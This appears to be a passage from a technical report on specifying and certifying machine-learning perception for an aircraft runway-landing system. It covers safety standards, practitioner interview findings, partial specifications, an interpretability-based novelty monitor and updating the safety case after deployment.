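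The industry standard will have two numbers, SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. A joint committee of the two standards bodies has worked on machine learning since 2019. The committee first described the gaps in existing practice in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year.

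The published target dates for this standard differ. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page gave 31 December 2026. A landing-system team should therefore check which version is in force before planning its certification. Kaakai and colleagues describe their data categories as a cornerstone of the standard, so the team would benefit from recording its ODD in those terms.

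More published documents cover road vehicles. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a sensor works as designed but cannot cope with glare. It addresses unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including its data, safety argument and monitoring in use.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, dates from 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. The National Academies committee calls it a good example of a tool for developing safety cases, because each claim needs evidence and reasoning. A novelty detector's safety case should therefore include the entries in the assumption column above, where reviewers can see them.

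AMLAS, published by researchers at the University of York in 2021, is a method, not a standard. Engineers follow it from safety requirements through data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety argument. Vardal and colleagues build on it with monitors meant to detect changes that could invalidate the safety case after deployment.

### What practitioners find difficult

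*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) identifies 17 difficulties from interviews with ten people who develop or study machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries.

Six interviewees described requirements that didn't specify how varied the data should be or when it was complete. One asked of the training images, "How much in rainy conditions, and how much should be in snowy situations?" Another knew of no good measure of variety. The runway specification partly solves this problem by listing dimensions and levels, but it doesn't set the number of training images at each level. The team needs learning curves to determine that number.

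Five interviewees had trouble choosing metrics and limits for monitors. They often had a confidence score but did not know how it related to correct behaviour. The "must reject" rule in the runway specification avoids this problem because it refers to the share of correct boxes, and the team sets the score threshold afterwards.

Four interviewees could observe only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details for commercial reasons. A team in that position cannot use a detector based on the model's internal features, so it should negotiate access to them before it buys the model. Heyn and colleagues likewise recommend avoiding restrictive protection of intellectual property.

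Monitors also use computing power and time. One interviewee said that a monitor in a car must be computationally very light and might run on a separate device. The runway detector has to score five images a second, so its specification should allow at most 200 milliseconds per image on the aircraft's hardware. Another interviewee objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and wanted the two to share it.

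Five interviewees found the safety standards at their companies unhelpful for machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but covers software only through its development process. These complaints predate ISO/PAS 8800, which may have addressed some of them. Because the sample was small and the companies' contacts proposed the candidates, the interviews are good evidence that these difficulties exist but not of how common they are.

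### Specifying perception in part

A more basic objection to the whole exercise is that no document can state the correct output for every image, or list every image on which the network will fail. The National Academies committee asks how anyone would specify that an image contains a car, and a runway poses the same problem.

The usual reply is that a partial specification still rules out many wrong answers. For example, a network might output the runway's four corners as eight image coordinates. If the engineers know the runway's dimensions and the camera's optics, they can calculate all eight from the camera's position and attitude. Position and attitude are only six numbers, so the eight coordinates of a correct answer must satisfy two conditions. A monitor can check these without a definition of a runway. The check would not catch a taxiway with the same proportions, and it cannot be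 used on a network that outputs only a box, because a box has just four coordinates.

Engineers can constrain a novelty detector in the same way. If *s(x, V)* is the score of scene *x* at visibility *V*, they can require

*s(x, V₁)* ≥ *s(x, V₂)* whenever *V₁* < *V₂*,

so that thicker fog never lowers the score. A random-number generator would break this rule in about half of all comparisons. A detector that ignores colour would pass, however, so the team needs a separate rule that red stripes must score higher than white ones in the same scene. Each rule covers only a change that someone has listed.

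*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies the idea to a network's internal features. The researchers trained a network to find runway corners in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They then split its representation into 512 directions, called atoms, each active in only some parts of an image. Runway geometry is common to all four sources, but colours and textures differ, so the researchers classed the half of the atoms whose activity varied least between sources as "content" and the other half as "style".

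Their condition for an acceptable network is that its output depends mostly on content. Content atoms accounted for 82 percent of the final stage's reliance in the trained network and 80 percent in a version trained without pretraining, a difference within the margin of error. Yet the average error on test images was 4.4 pixels for the first network and 7.4 for the second. The condition may be necessary, but meeting it does not make a network accurate.

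The researchers also built a monitor that looks for content during the landing. It treats the image as out of scope by default, and each active selected atom can only raise its estimate that the network can handle the image. With 34 atoms, most of them content atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96.

The test was easy because the monitor only had to distinguish crops that contained the runway from crops with all four runway corners outside the picture. The test included no unfamiliar markings, and a red-striped runway might well activate the same edge and tarmac atoms as a white one. The researchers had also derived the atoms from the test images. They acknowledge that if all four sources show clear skies, atoms that respond to clear skies would count as content. The result supports a requirement such as "reject images in which the network finds no runway structure", which is useful but much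 narrower than novelty detection.

### Revising the specification after deployment

Once the system is flying, the team can begin to check the assumptions it could not test. It logs every alarm with its images, but misses raise no alarm. The team can find some of them by reviewing a random sample of accepted images, as described earlier, but this is slow.

A faster method is available for landing. The National Academies committee notes that a self-driving car predicts where other vehicles will go and can observe where they went a few seconds later. Similarly, once an aircraft is on the ground, engineers can use its recorded position and attitude, together with the runway's surveyed coordinates, to calculate where the runway was in every image. They can then compare these locations with the network's boxes to find wrong outputs that raised no alarm and alarms on images that the network handled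 correctly. This method will not find novelties that the network processed correctly without an alarm, but those did no harm.

The team should decide in advance which results would overturn the safety argument. The calculation above implies that a wrong box from a novel input gets past the detector once in 200,000 approaches. At that rate, the expected number in the airline's first 20,000 approaches is 0.1, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5 percent. If the airline finds two, the team should conclude that the argument's figures are wrong, even if the cross-check prevented an accident both times.

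Hodge and colleagues want an update strategy that sets out the immediate response to an alert, how engineers assess its impact, and how they correct the cause. Suppose an airport paints its stripes red and the detector misses them. The team first removes that airport from the ODD, then searches its recordings for similar paint and estimates how many other landings could be affected.

Kaakai and colleagues describe two ways in which service experience can change an ODD. Engineers can add a missing parameter, such as stripe colour, or change the range of an existing one, such as take-off speed. If the team adds stripe colour and permits only white, an airport's report or a simple colour check could reveal a violation. To permit landings on red-striped runways, the team has to collect separate images of them for training and verification, then retrain the network. The National Academies committee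 adds that other parts of the system may need to change. For example, a car's planning software may have to learn to behave appropriately around a new type of vehicle.

Retraining can invalidate earlier results. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to data or models can greatly change a system's behaviour, and it finds little guidance in research or standards on evaluating learned components during operation. The team therefore has to repeat the whole verification, not just the tests on red stripes. It must remeasure the point at which the network's performance falls by 10 percentage points, because the "must reject" levels depend on it, and recalibrate the threshold. The verification team also has to replace red stripes with another held-out kind. Until reviewers approve the revised safety case, the aircraft should keep the old network and stay away from the repainted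 runway.
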